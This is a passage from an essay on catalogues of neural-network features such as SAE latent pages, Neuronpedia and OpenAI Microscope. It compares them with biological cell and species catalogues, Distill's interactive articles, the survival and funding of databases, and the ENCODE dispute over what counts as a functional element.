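| Names | Marker genes, sometimes a shared ontology | Formal rules, type specimens and synonyms | A number and a free-text description |
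| Versions | Numbered, for some taxonomies | A permanent identifier for each download | The SAE's name, but usually no version for the page |
| Main sampling bias | Cells that survive extraction, few human donors | Places and species that people choose to record | The text used for training and examples |
| Completeness | The share of cells with a type | The share of known species with records | No known total |

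The closest counterpart to a cell in a language model is an activation vector rather than a latent. Cells exist before anyone sorts them, so biologists disagree about how to group them but not about whether they exist. Researchers likewise record activation vectors before dividing the data into entries. But each cell belongs to one cluster, whereas an SAE describes each vector as a sum of many latents. Activation Atlas is closer to a census because it puts each vector in one square of a grid. A library of neurons is closer to a fly brain map, since both start with units that the system itself determines.

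Networks are much easier to study than brains. Sequencing destroys the cells it measures, and the 7 million cells in the mouse census were equivalent to only about 5% of one brain. A researcher with a model's weights can record every activation on a text, change any unit and start again with an exact copy. This makes disagreement between catalogues harder to justify. A cell type may be missing from a second fly because the two flies differ, but if a latent is missing from a second SAE trained on the same activations, the difference must come from the method because the network is identical.

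The Common Coordinate Framework lets researchers compare positions in different mice because every mouse brain has much the same layout. Separately trained networks have no such shared layout, so layer 10, for example, may have different functions in each. Layer and site are still useful for locating features within one network, and a base model and its chat version probably remain similar enough to compare directly.

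Researchers already compare latents from different models by running the same text through both, and with a fixed public collection of texts, this method could substitute for shared coordinates. Each latent would have a profile, p = (a₁, a₂, …, a_N), where aᵢ is its highest activation in the i-th excerpt. Researchers could compare profiles from any two models, even if the models tokenize text differently. The method would share GBIF's weakness, because it could not distinguish latents that differ only on texts missing from the collection.

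A latent's number works partly like a type specimen. It refers to fixed weights, so users can correct the description without losing track of the entry. But type specimens are useful because taxonomists compare other specimens with them, and feature catalogues have no agreed way to record that latents in different SAEs are the same, so every new SAE starts a new set of names. A list of synonyms would help if it could also record splitting, where one latent corresponds to several in another SAE. For example, the eleven San Francisco latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet are not synonyms of one another. In the opposite case, where Schlegel and colleagues could not separate two hemibrain types, they joined the names, as in "SIP078,SIP080".

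Only a small share of latents have the independent checks listed in the table, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on inputs often differ from those based on outputs. Patch-seq results suggest looking for agreement at a coarser level. If several latents about cities respond to different texts but have the same effect on the output, the group may be a better catalogue entry than any of its members. Matryoshka SAEs would be well suited to testing this because their dictionaries are nested.

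**Bias and completeness.** The missing entries in both biological catalogues often have a known cause. Yao and colleagues reported that large neurons, such as Purkinje cells, were probably underrepresented because they break easily during extraction. They then used a gentler method based on cell nuclei to add 1,687 nuclei from the midbrain and hindbrain. Feature catalogues have similar gaps. For example, Gemma Scope's SAEs perform worse on multilingual text. Running more text through a model is far easier than obtaining another human brain, so catalogue makers could correct many of these gaps with suitably chosen text.

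Measuring how much of a neural network remains uncatalogued is harder. Schlegel and colleagues could report that 98% of neurons in the central brain had a cell type because they had counted the neurons. The share of variance that an SAE explains is only a rough measure of coverage, since a rare feature may contribute almost nothing to it. Methods for estimating the number of unseen species won't help until researchers can match latents reliably.

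The mouse census also has MapMyCells, a tool that matches a researcher's own cells to the census's cell types. A similar tool for feature catalogues would take a new SAE and list which latents match existing entries, which split or merge them, and which have no match. Researchers could then concentrate on testing the unmatched latents, which would include both new features and accidents of training.

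## Interactive articles and the Distill journal

Many readers first see entries from a catalogue in a research article, where the authors have chosen which ones to show. A printed article has room for perhaps a dozen neurons out of thousands, so readers can't tell whether those neurons are typical or the best the authors could find. If only 1% of a network's 10,000 neurons had a clear meaning, there would still be 100 good examples, more than enough to fill the figures, and the article would look the same as if 90% were clear.

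An interactive article has figures that readers can operate, so it can let them open any neuron. Readers who open 20 neurons at random can expect to find about 18 clear ones if 90% of all the neurons are clear. If only 1% are clear, they have an 82% chance of finding none (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Authors could print a random sample instead, but readers would have to trust that it was random.

The Activation Atlas article appeared in Distill, a journal for interactive articles. It compares how InceptionV1 recognises fireboats and streetcars. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues admitted that they had "cherry-picked" the examples for brevity, but they also included a viewer in which readers could explore all the layers.

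### Research debt

Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research established Distill in March 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)*. That month two of its editors, Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, argued that researchers put too little effort into explaining their ideas. In a group of N researchers who all try to follow one another's work, each spends roughly

a + bN

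where a is the effort of explaining one's own work and b is the effort of understanding one colleague's. With 100 researchers, a = 10 hours and b = 5 hours, each person spends about 510 hours. If everyone spends twice as long explaining, and this reduces b to 4 hours, the total falls to 420. The same reasoning favours shared catalogues, because one group can collect a neuron's strongest examples once for everybody.

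Olah and Carter thought that plenty of people wanted to explain research ideas but could not build a career on it. Explaining an idea well can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, yet other researchers don't regard the explanation as a real contribution. Distill's founders hoped that a journal would give explanations and visualizations the status of ordinary papers. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, criticized the launch as overhyped and noted that most of the authors were Google employees.

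### How Distill reviewed an article

Distill kept each article in a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and reviewers commented through the repository's issue tracker. Readers could read the exchange between reviewers and authors, see how an article had changed, and propose corrections. By August 2018, Distill had published 12 papers and reached more than a million readers (Distill, 2018).

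The Distill article Activation Atlas links to three reviews, two anonymous and one by the researcher David Bau. Shan Carter and Chris Olah, two of its authors, were also editors of the journal, which is presumably why Phillip Isola was acting editor. Distill often needed independent editors because many people in its small field knew one another.

The article also came with notebooks, documents containing code that readers can run in a web browser. Readers could use one to compare other pairs of classes and search for new patches that fool the network. By August 2018, about 3% of readers of Distill articles with notebooks had opened one. That was more than 6,000 people, far more than would review a paper.

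### Why Distill stopped

On July 2, 2021, the editors announced a one-year hiatus, which later became indefinite. They no longer believed that a journal could solve the academic credit problem. In their experience, more liberal institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while more conservative ones still didn't count it (Distill, 2021). This was an impression, not a measurement, but it deserves some weight because they had founded the journal on the opposite belief.

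The editors also decided that the main obstacle was the effort and unusual combination of scientific and design skills that interactive articles require, rather than the lack of a venue. The editors were volunteers, and they had often spent 50 hours or more improving an early submission.

Helping authors made it harder for editors to judge submissions fairly, because an editor who had spent weeks supporting an author then had to accept or reject the article. Some authors offered their editors co-authorship, which would have created a conflict of interest. The editors also held back several of their own articles because critics saw the journal as a way for editors to promote themselves. Several volunteers burned out, and reviews became slower.

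The editors expected most work of this kind to move to self-publication. They argued that authors who organize their own feedback often get faster and more useful comments than a journal provides. This is plausible when the aim is to improve a draft, but such feedback is less reassuring for readers, who usually can't see what the reviewers said or whether the authors dealt with their objections.

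The editors recommended VISxAI, a workshop on using visualization to explain AI, to authors who still wanted a venue. Another outlet was The Parametric Press, a digital magazine that sought proposals in late 2018 and spent four months helping authors with programming, design and editing. Both began before the hiatus, and neither specializes in catalogues of neural networks.

### Whether readers use the interactive parts

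*Communicating with Interactive Articles*, which Fred Hohman, Matthew Conlen and others published in Distill in 2020, reviewed research on whether interactive articles help people learn. Conlen's dissertation, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (2021), includes a version of the review.

Some techniques seem to help readers remember. Kim and colleagues found that people remembered data better if they had to guess the trend before seeing it. Quizzes also improve recall, especially when readers learn the right answers afterwards. The evidence on layout is less consistent. In one study, readers preferred stepping or scrolling through a story to reading a static article, but there was no significant difference in engagement between stepping and scrolling. In another, people understood a story better as a series of slides than as a scrolling page. Researchers still disagree about whether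 animations generally explain things better than well-designed static pictures.

Hohman told Storybench that interactive techniques give "a moderate boost in information retention". But remembering an article is different from judging whether its claims are true, so these experiments provide little direct evidence that a viewer helps readers notice a badly labelled neuron.

Many readers never use the interactive parts. Gregor Aisch, a graphics editor at the New York Times, reported that 85% of readers didn't click the buttons in one popular graphic. Royal (2023) had heard from journalists at several news organizations that interactive charts took too much time and didn't improve comprehension.

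Conlen and his co-authors recorded how people used three interactive articles about music and data analysis. The figures below are for desktop readers:

| Article | Interactive part | Readers who used it |
|---|---|---|
| *Beat Basics* | Playing rhythms | 85% |
| *The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* | Buttons with details of three algorithms | About 45% |
| *How To: Tune a Guitar* | Tuning all six strings | 23% |
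| *How To: Tune a Guitar* | Playing an example of beat frequencies | 14% |
| *How To: Tune a Guitar* | Changing that example | 2% |

Simple features near the centre of an article attracted many more readers than detailed, optional ones. In the guide to dimensionality reduction, only about 15% of readers clicked an algorithm button and then explored the resulting picture. Checking a catalogue entry takes similar effort, since the reader has to open it and then study its examples.

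Aisch later clarified that his figure was not an argument against interaction. As quoted in FlowingData's *Interactive visualization is still alive*, he advised against hiding important content behind a click and pointed out that "15% of readers isn't nobody." An article about features could follow this advice by showing a random sample on the page and putting the rest in a viewer.

Low use is a bigger problem for teaching than for checking claims. If 3% of an article's 10,000 readers open a viewer and try ten neurons each, they will make 3,000 checks. One reader who finds a clear counterexample can inform everyone else if there is somewhere to report it, such as Distill's public issue tracker.

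### Publication by laboratories

Anthropic publishes interactive articles on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, without journal review. These range from long papers to the informal notes in *Circuits Updates*, some of which the team does not expect to develop into papers.

A note from June 2026 shows why such a format is useful. Kevin Der and colleagues averaged a model's activations over a whole conversation turn before training an SAE on them. A judge model chose the resulting latents over ordinary ones as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But the new latents scored 74% at picking out a turn from a set of ten, compared with 95% for ordinary latents. Anthropic could share this mixed result early, with a clear warning that it was preliminary. Distill's editors had worried in 2018 that their own standards discouraged authors from doing this.

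Some articles in the Thread receive public comments from outside researchers. *Toy Models of Superposition*, for example, ends with invited comments that include attempts to replicate its results. A replication can be more informative than a journal's decision to accept a paper, because readers can see what the researchers tried. But the authors choose whom to invite, and no independent editor can reject the article.

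A laboratory also decides how much of its evidence outsiders can inspect. The case studies in the HeadVis article concern Claude Haiku 3.5, but the public demonstration covers only a subset of that model's attention heads and includes stored explanations of attention scores for only a few of the article's examples. Readers can browse every head of Gemma 3 1B, but they can't use those heads to judge whether the ones in the case studies are typical of Haiku 3.5.

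Luger and colleagues released the code for the viewer, along with a specification for the software needed to run it on other models. They suggest asking Claude to write that software. The release helps researchers who have a model's weights, but not those who want to check the results on Haiku 3.5, whose weights are not public. Activation Atlas was easier to check because InceptionV1 was openly available.

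### The costs of an interactive article

Making a good interactive article often takes much longer than writing a static one, and may require a team with several kinds of expertise. Conlen developed a tool called Fidyll to reduce the programming involved. In three examples, it cut the code, excluding the text, by an average of 88%. He and his colleagues chose the examples, so other authors may save less. Authors still have to decide which figures would be useful and check that they are correct.

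Time spent on an interactive article is hard to justify to a hiring committee that counts papers, because the author could have written another paper instead. Distill considered only articles that differed substantially from anything formally published elsewhere, so an author could not solve this problem by publishing the same work twice. The editors thought this rule was necessary for people to treat Distill as a proper journal.

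Interactive work is also hard to review. A referee can examine every figure in a printed paper, but not every entry in a viewer with thousands. Distill had a similar problem with its 2018 prize for outstanding explanations. The prize received 59 submissions, including lecture series many hours long, and the editors had no good process for evaluating them.

A reviewer of a catalogue could test the descriptions of randomly chosen entries and publish a list of the entries checked. This would take more work than an ordinary review, so it may be best to reserve it for influential articles. Distill's editors made a similar suggestion in 2021. When they published discussions of disputed papers, they found that reviewers worked far harder if they thought their comments mattered and would count as a contribution.

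Interactive figures can also disappear when someone saves an article. One stored text copy of the HeadVis article has only "Loading Figure" in place of each of 20 figures. The captions remain, so a reader can still learn that one head attends strongly only for certain years, but can't see the measurements behind the claim. Conlen's dissertation avoids this by printing a still image of each interactive figure and explaining what readers could do in the original.

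However, a still image preserves only the view that the author selected, while the viewer was meant to let readers choose their own. Preserving that choice requires a copy of the data and the program that displays it. Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* reports that the Internet Archive holds copies of the journal's articles. The Parametric Press offers each article as a file that readers can download and run without the original website. This works well when all the data fit in the file, but a viewer that runs a language model on request also needs the model.

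## How long catalogues last and who pays for them

Network catalogues are too new for anyone to know how long they usually last. Biologists have published databases online since the early 1990s, and two studies counted how many survived.

### Survival of biological databases

Attwood, Agit and Ellis followed 326 public databases over 18 years (*Longevity of biological databases*, 2015). More than 60% went offline and another 14% stayed online without further updates, so at most 26% were still maintained. Most of the databases that survived were important to their institution's main work and received core funding from it.

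Imker (2018), in *25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases*, identified 1,727 databases described in the journal *Nucleic Acids Research* between 1991 and 2016 and tested the web addresses of all but a few. Among databases first described from 2001 onwards, the share still available fell by 3.8% with each year of age. This seems to mean percentage points, because the decline was linear. Fifteen years at that rate would leave 43%, close to the 39.5% of databases from 1991–2001 that still worked, whereas a compound loss would leave 56%.

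The two studies therefore agree fairly well, although the databases Imker studied should have lasted longer than average. The journal chose databases of broad interest, and in 2009 its editors threatened to stop publishing database articles by senior authors who neglected their databases. Imker also counted a database as available whether or not anyone still updated it.

Some addresses still loaded but led to a closure notice, a university's home page or an unrelated online shop. Imker counted these databases as lost. Anyone who checks old links to a network catalogue should count such links as lost too, even though they would pass an automatic test.

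Heavily cited databases survived more often. Of those in the top quarter by citations, 80% were still available, compared with 44% in the bottom quarter. This partly supports a view that the Digital Curation Centre attributes to Galperin, that databases with useful content usually survive by finding a new funder or host. But the other 20% of the top quarter had either disappeared or moved somewhere that Imker's test missed.

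### Why popular databases run short of money

According to Imker, computing and storage are now cheap enough that they no longer limit most biological databases. Paying staff to check new data, repair software and answer users is harder. Imker cites a survey of more than 200 database providers in which over 90% had less than three years of secured funding.

Heavy use doesn't guarantee stable funding. KEGG, a database of genes and biochemical pathways, had 16,832 citations, the second-highest total in Imker's study, yet it moved to a model that relies partly on subscriptions or donations. So did TAIR, the main database for *Arabidopsis*, a small plant used as a model organism in genetics. Subscriptions can make a database less dependent on a single grant, but they would be a poor fit for a neural network catalogue if they restricted access, because many readers need only one entry to check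 a claim in a paper, and few would pay for that.

Changes in funders' priorities can also threaten databases that a whole field uses. *Model organism databases* (Oliver, Lock and colleagues, 2016) warned that new policies at major funding agencies were putting professionally maintained databases at risk. SCOPe, a database of protein structures, was relying on volunteered staff time while its team looked for new funding, according to a notice on its website in April 2018.

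The Scientist's *Save Our Data* argues that most large collections of biological data begin with one enthusiastic researcher and last only as long as that enthusiasm does. By contrast, partnerships of people and organisations run most of the successful biodiversity databases, according to Costello (2014).

Funders often look at citations when deciding what to support, but researchers don't always cite the databases they use. Imker describes a study of two protein databases in which formal citations understated use by 11.1% and 27.8% compared with mentions in the text. Network catalogues probably have the same problem, because citation counts don't include links from a paper to a latent's page. Authors who want a catalogue to survive can help by citing it formally as well as linking to it.

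### The condition of older network catalogues

OpenAI meant Microscope to provide "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparison of networks, according to its website, as quoted in The Next Web's *Is this what machines see when they dream?* (2020). OpenAI's announcement was still online in August 2026, with links to the collection and no closing date or reason for closing, but Microscope's pages and image files may no longer load. VentureBeat reported that the collection held millions of images and that a Creative Commons licence allowed reuse, so others were free to keep copies.

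Lucid, the free software that generated Microscope's images, was last changed on February 6, 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, which lists the project as archived. Nobody can change an archived GitHub project without reopening it. Lucid was written for the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Its GitHub page lists no support for version 2 and describes the maintainers as volunteers who can't offer much technical help. When Google's Colab service dropped the old version of TensorFlow, someone adapted a copy of Lucid to the new one. The open licence made this possible, but the original notebooks no longer work in Colab.

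*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) reports that Neuroscope has not kept up with newer language models. An Ecosyste.ms listing updated in September 2024 gives March 6, 2024 as the date of the last change to the code behind OpenAI's 2023 neuron descriptions. The data from both projects may still be usable, since a finished dataset needs no changes. Neuronpedia reused only their data on GPT-2 Small, so it doesn't back up their data on other models.

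Activation Atlas has lasted well as an article. Google Research's text was still available in August 2026, five years after Distill stopped publishing.

Other people have begun to rebuild parts of Microscope. In the summer of 2026, Akanksha Devkar published a browser for 5,804 neurons of InceptionV1 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Each neuron's page has one optimized image and the ten ImageNet photographs that excite the neuron most, along with the part of each photograph that matters most. The accompanying dataset has about 63,800 rows, or roughly eleven per neuron. A note on the site describes the images as evidence, "not definitive semantic labels for neurons". Youngjin Shin's playground, also called *Feature Visualization*, covers more than 1,500 units of the same network.

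These projects show that a catalogue of a public network can be replaced. They don't restore the original, because Microscope covered several other networks and Devkar's pages have new addresses. A 2020 paper's link to unit 4c:447 still points to Microscope, so a reader would have to work out which new page shows the same unit.

Rebuilt catalogues can break too. Hugging Face's *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* offers up to 100 images for each of 2,560 neurons in a version of CLIP, but its full viewer has crashed. The sample links in its instructions still contain the placeholder "your-username", so they produce an error if copied unchanged. The files may be intact, but checking them requires some programming skill.

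### Neuronpedia's funding

In 2023 Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, gave Neuronpedia $2,500 after seeing a working demonstration. Chen estimated that the work would have cost $10,000–20,000 at market rates. Comments on the project's Manifund page mention another grant of $25,000 from a funder called "EV". By February 9, 2024, Lin had spent all the earlier funding and was paying for the site personally.

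Lin was then asking for $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year. Converted to annual amounts, the budget was:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000, possibly more |
| Servers and databases | $36,000–60,000 |
| Contractors and other help | $36,000 |
| Lin's living costs | $60,000–84,000 |

Servers and databases made up at most about a quarter of Neuronpedia's costs, so its largest cost was people, as in biology. Lin worked more than 70 hours a week and did all the programming, design, maintenance and fundraising. If Lin had fallen ill or taken a new job at that point, the project could have ended even if the servers were paid for.

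The Long Term Future Fund then agreed to support the site. In March 2025 Lin also thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund and AISTOF, a fund for AI safety projects. By October 2026 Neuronpedia's list of supporters included Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. The list doesn't give amounts or end dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the money will last or how much comes from any one source.

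The public can also donate to Neuronpedia and related software through a page called *Decode*. The page lists Ashgro Inc as the fiscal host, which receives and manages money on the project's behalf. A copy from October 2025 shows one donor, David Chanin, who also trains SAEs for Neuronpedia. Small donations are therefore unlikely to replace a large grant.

Having several funders makes Neuronpedia safer than it was in 2024, but it still lacks the backing of a larger institution with a permanent budget, an advantage of the long-lived databases that Attwood and colleagues studied. The catalogue is central to its own organisation's work, but that organisation depends on grants. Three years of survival is also weak evidence of durability, because nearly nine in ten biological databases would last that long at the rate Imker measured.

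Anthropic helps fund Neuronpedia and supplies much of its material. Anthropic or researchers in its fellowship programme produced five of the nine releases featured on the site's home page in October 2026. If Anthropic changed its research priorities, Neuronpedia could lose both money and new material. A host in this position might also hesitate to publish results that make a funder's methods look bad. There is no sign that Neuronpedia has done so, and the site includes AxBench, whose main result was unfavourable to SAEs. It also hosts work from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, universities and independent researchers, so it would still have material if one laboratory withdrew.

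The best protection against all these risks is that anyone can copy the code and data. The public datasets would fit on one large hard drive, but Neuronpedia's team manages the storage that holds them. If the money ran out before anyone else had made a complete copy, the downloads could disappear along with the site. A university library could remove much of that risk cheaply by keeping a second copy, although the copy would not preserve the live tools.

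### When researchers stop studying the model

A catalogue can also lose its value if researchers stop studying the model it describes, even while every page still works. The entries remain true of that model, but fewer people have a reason to read or correct them.

This risk is greater for language models because new ones appear so often. Neuroscope covers models whose neurons have a single input value. Many newer models have gated neurons, which combine two values, a gate g and an input u:

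a = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g))

The activation a is positive when g and u have the same sign. It is about 5.3 when g = 2 and u = 3, and about 0.8 when g = −1 and u = −3. Since Swish never falls below about −0.28, positive activations from two negative values are usually much smaller, and a page that shows only the strongest positive activations would leave them out.

Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron for which this matters. Neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, makes the word "again" more likely. Both values are negative only 17.34% of the time, but the strongest activations in those cases occur where "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once". The researchers found no obvious pattern in the cases where both values are positive, and Neuroscope's format would have shown only those cases. Keeping an old catalogue online therefore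 doesn't make its format suitable for newer models.

Still, some models stay in use for years. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and people were building new browsers for it in 2026. Neuronpedia still lists GPT-2 Small beside models released in 2026. Researchers keep returning to these networks partly because they can compare their results with earlier ones, so a good catalogue may keep the model it covers in use for longer.

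### Keeping entries usable

Imker argues that when a database can't continue, its makers can merge it with another, move it or archive it rather than let it vanish. Moving data is much easier while someone still understands the format. Of 53 databases in Imker's study that began before the web or alongside it, 40 moved to the web, and 18 of those were still available in late 2016.

GLUScope is a good model for a small catalogue. Along with the website, Gerstner and Schütze publicly released the code, the 45,734 texts they ran through the model, and a dataset of every neuron's strongest activations. The website shows only a few selected neurons, but anyone can use the dataset to make a page for another without running the model on all the texts again. If the website disappeared, a reader with the other files could recreate it.

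Hugging Face and GitHub are run by companies, though, and neither has an archive's duty to keep files indefinitely. Imker shared code on GitHub but also deposited it, with the data, in the University of Illinois's data bank under a DOI. A DOI can still lead to the data after they move if someone updates its record. A similar deposit for a catalogue of latents should include the SAE's weights, the exact name of the model, the sample of text, and the descriptions as they stood on a given date. The weights and text would let others regenerate the examples, but the descriptions need to be saved too because a language model may word them differently the next time.

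Outsiders cannot rebuild a catalogue when the model is private. If Anthropic removed its pages on Claude 3 Sonnet's latents, nobody else could run the model to recreate them. The same is true of the GPT-4o dictionary in which OpenAI found the "toxic persona" latent. For such catalogues, outsiders can preserve only a static copy of the published pages.

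## Whether a catalogue can be a result in itself

Maintaining a catalogue takes money and time, so funders, journals and hiring committees have to judge what kind of contribution it makes. The three main positions on this question set different standards for an entry such as "latent 7 responds to the names of rivers".

A catalogue may be an instrument whose value depends on what people find with it. The description of latent 7 could then be wrong without doing much harm, as long as it leads someone to an experiment worth running. Researchers have often used catalogues this way. For example, they first noticed the rhyming attention head because one of its examples looked odd, and closer analysis led to the explanation. To be a good instrument, a catalogue still has to help researchers find things faster or more reliably than the alternatives do.

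A catalogue may instead count as evidence once someone draws a claim from it. The philosopher Sabina Leonelli, who treats data as research products in their own right, has defended a similar view. Accuracy matters more for evidence than for an instrument, because a false record can make a false claim look well supported. The same records can also support claims that their makers never considered. For example, Sun and colleagues used Neuronpedia's activation densities as evidence when they studied latents that are active unusually often.

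The most ambitious position is that a catalogue is a result in itself. Anyone who publishes a systematic list asserts that the things on it exist, and that assertion can be wrong. If latent 7 is labelled "river names" but stays inactive on "Danube" and "Nile", its entry is false, even if nobody has ever used that entry. Someone who claims the list is complete can also be wrong if something is missing.

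A catalogue can be a tool, evidence, and a result at the same time. A star chart helps astronomers point a telescope, provides evidence about the shape of the galaxy, and records where the stars are. The disagreement is over whether a list can count as knowledge before anyone uses it.

### Collecting without a hypothesis

Some scientists object that collecting data without a hypothesis isn't proper research. In *Exploratory Experiments*, Franklin (2005) answers them by comparing two studies of yeast.

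In the 1980s, Lynna Hereford and her collaborators wanted to know why yeast cells make more histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, as they prepare to divide. The team suspected that the histone genes became more active, so every few minutes they measured the amount of histone mRNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions for making a protein. Their technique, the Northern blot, measures one kind of mRNA at a time. In about two decades of such work, biologists found roughly 100 yeast genes whose activity follows the cell's cycle of growth and division.

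In 1998, Paul Spellman and colleagues made about 400,000 measurements with microarrays, which measure the mRNA of thousands of genes at once. Using Fourier analysis, they found about 800 genes whose mRNA levels rose and fell in regular cycles. They had no hypothesis about any particular gene, and their stated aim was a "comprehensive catalog". They posted the data on a website, and other laboratories analysed it for their own purposes.

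Franklin distinguishes two kinds of theory that can guide an experiment. Hereford's team had a local theory, a set of beliefs about histones in particular. Spellman's team had only a background theory. They knew that cells change by switching genes on and off, so they knew mRNA was worth measuring. Franklin argues that exploring without a local theory is efficient when an instrument can measure many things at once, because something interesting will probably turn up, whereas most attempts with a narrow instrument would find nothing.

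Exploring without a background theory is much riskier. The physicist George Darwin reportedly recommended trying a crazy experiment now and then, such as blowing a trumpet at the tulips every morning. Probably nothing would happen, but if something did, it would be a breakthrough.

Neural networks are well suited to broad exploration because a researcher can record every activation, but they lack a strong background theory. Spellman's team already knew what a gene was when they catalogued yeast genes, whereas Olah and Jermyn say in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that even thinking of a model in terms of features is still open to debate. Franklin contrasts the yeast study with a kind of exploration, described by the historian Friedrich Steinle, in which scientists lack a settled set of concepts. SAE catalogues seem closer to this kind, so the success of the yeast catalogue is only weak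 evidence that they will succeed too.

*Varieties of Exploratory Experiment* (2007) gives another example from the work of the biochemist Jean Brachet. He altered the normal workings of cells and looked for changes that accompanied the presence of nucleic acids. Most feature pages record only what happens when a model reads ordinary text. Adding the effects of steering to every page would bring a catalogue closer to Brachet's practice.

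Franklin's argument is about efficiency, which fits the view that a catalogue is an instrument. But the yeast study also supports the view that a catalogue can be a result. Each of its 800 or so entries is a claim that one gene's activity rises and falls with the cell cycle, which another laboratory could disprove.

### Credit for collecting

Margaret Dayhoff's *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure* (1965) was the first computer-based collection of protein sequences. The first edition covered about 70 proteins in just under 100 pages. Strasser's *Collecting, Comparing, and Computing Sequences* (2010) describes how biochemists used the book but thought little of the work that went into it. One Nobel laureate addressed Dayhoff and her team as "Compilers".

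In 1969 Dayhoff applied to join the American Society of Biological Chemists. The biochemist John Edsall replied that a candidate had to show research that was clearly her own, and that the Atlas "scarcely fits into this pattern". Another biochemist discouraged her because she did not do experiments. Strasser thinks gender probably played a part, since women did almost all the work on the Atlas.

The biochemists underestimated how much judgement the work required. Dayhoff complained that nearly every paper reporting a sequence contained at least one typographical error. Her team couldn't look up the correct sequence, so they had to evaluate the experimental data behind each one. Each corrected sequence they printed was a claim about a protein, and it could have been wrong.

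The collection also led to conclusions that no single entry could support. If one position in a protein changes from amino acid A to B, and later from B to C, someone who compares the first and last versions will see only one difference. Dayhoff and her colleague Richard Eck used all the sequences in the Atlas to calculate how often each amino acid replaced another, and from this they estimated the number of hidden changes. Two versions of the protein cytochrome c with 52 visible differences had probably undergone as many as 92 changes. Molecular evolutionists widely used a later version of this calculation, the PAM matrix.

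Edsall could reply that the matrix was the discovery and the list was only evidence for it. That seems right about the matrix, but the corrected sequences were claims of their own.

Atlases may also train their readers' judgement, as the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison have described in scientific atlases. Dayhoff's Atlas printed the same protein from several species in alignment, so that readers could see which parts evolution had preserved. Feature pages might similarly train people to recognise a suspicious description, but this needs testing, since Borowski and colleagues found that experts were no better than other people at using feature visualizations to predict what activates a channel.

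Institutions now give more credit for collecting. The Maryland Department of Human Services says researchers have cited the Atlas more than 4,000 times. *Nucleic Acids Research* publishes descriptions of databases, and other journals accept data papers, which explain how a dataset was made and need not draw a conclusion from it. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a track for datasets and benchmarks. Researchers who build a feature catalogue therefore have places to publish it.

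Publication of this kind shows that reviewers found a collection useful and well documented. It is weaker evidence that the entries are true, because reviewers can't check millions of them. Citations have a similar limit. Edsall told Dayhoff that he used the Atlas mainly as a source of data and had read little of its interpretation, so a citation from him would not have shown whether he accepted her conclusions.

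### The ENCODE dispute

A dispute in genetics shows how much a catalogue's results can depend on what counts as an entry. ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, is a project to identify all the functional parts of the human genome. Marginal Revolution's *The Battle over Junk DNA* (2013) describes it as the work of 440 scientists at 32 laboratories. In September 2012 the consortium announced that it could assign a biochemical function to 80% of the genome.

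The evidence came from 1,640 datasets and 147 types of cell, according to *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders*. The broad rule for inclusion required a stretch of DNA to take part in at least one biochemical event, such as being copied into RNA, in at least one type of cell. The New York Times then reported that at least 80% of this DNA was "active and needed", although the rule required only activity.

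In *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013) attacked ENCODE's claim that 80% of the human genome is functional. Harmful mutations tend to die out in DNA that matters to an organism, so that DNA changes more slowly over evolutionary time. By current estimates, natural selection preserves less than 10% of the human genome in this way. If 80% were functional, at least 70% of the genome would keep its function without selection to maintain it. Graur and colleagues called this conclusion absurd and blamed it chiefly on ENCODE's definition of function.

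ENCODE used a "causal role" definition, under which a function is anything an element does. Its critics preferred a "selected effect" definition, under which a function is the effect that explains why the element exists. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* illustrates the difference with a car that hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian dents the car's hood, but nobody would say that the function of pedestrians is to dent hoods.

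A rule that requires only one event in one type of cell has a further weakness, which is that coverage can only rise as researchers do more experiments. Suppose that each experiment marks a random 1% of the genome by pure chance. After 160 independent experiments, the share marked at least once is

1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 80%

ENCODE's measurements were certainly not random, but the figure of 80% can't show that by itself.

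The critics' figure was open to challenge too. *The extent of functionality in the human genome* points out that conservation is relative. Researchers judge whether a region has changed slowly by comparing it largely with transposable elements, sequences that can copy themselves to new places in the genome. They assume that most of these have no function. If they are wrong, selection may preserve more than 10% of the genome. This is a good reason to doubt the precision of the lower figure, but it doesn't establish the higher one.

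Others mainly faulted the presentation of the work. *Ten things you should know about transposable elements* notes that ENCODE had technically assigned only biochemical activity to most of the genome, and that critics blamed the consortium for failing to prevent the misinterpretation.

Members of the consortium gave a fuller answer two years later in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (Kellis, Wold and colleagues, 2014). They accepted that the gap between active and conserved DNA raised the question of whether all the active regions were functional. They recommended combining biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence, because each kind has different weaknesses.

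Later descriptions of the catalogue are more cautious. *Perspectives on ENCODE* reports nearly a million human entries and calls them "candidate" regulatory elements that may have a function. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* counts a biochemical activity as functional only if it has a mechanistic role in regulating genes or the genome. *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)* had already used the word "candidate" before the 2012 announcement, so this caution was partly a return to earlier practice.

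A catalogue's central claim is its definition of what counts as an entry. Critics suspected that some of the activity was noise or experimental error, but the two sides could have agreed on every measurement and still disputed the 80% figure, because they disagreed about what makes a stretch of DNA a functional element.

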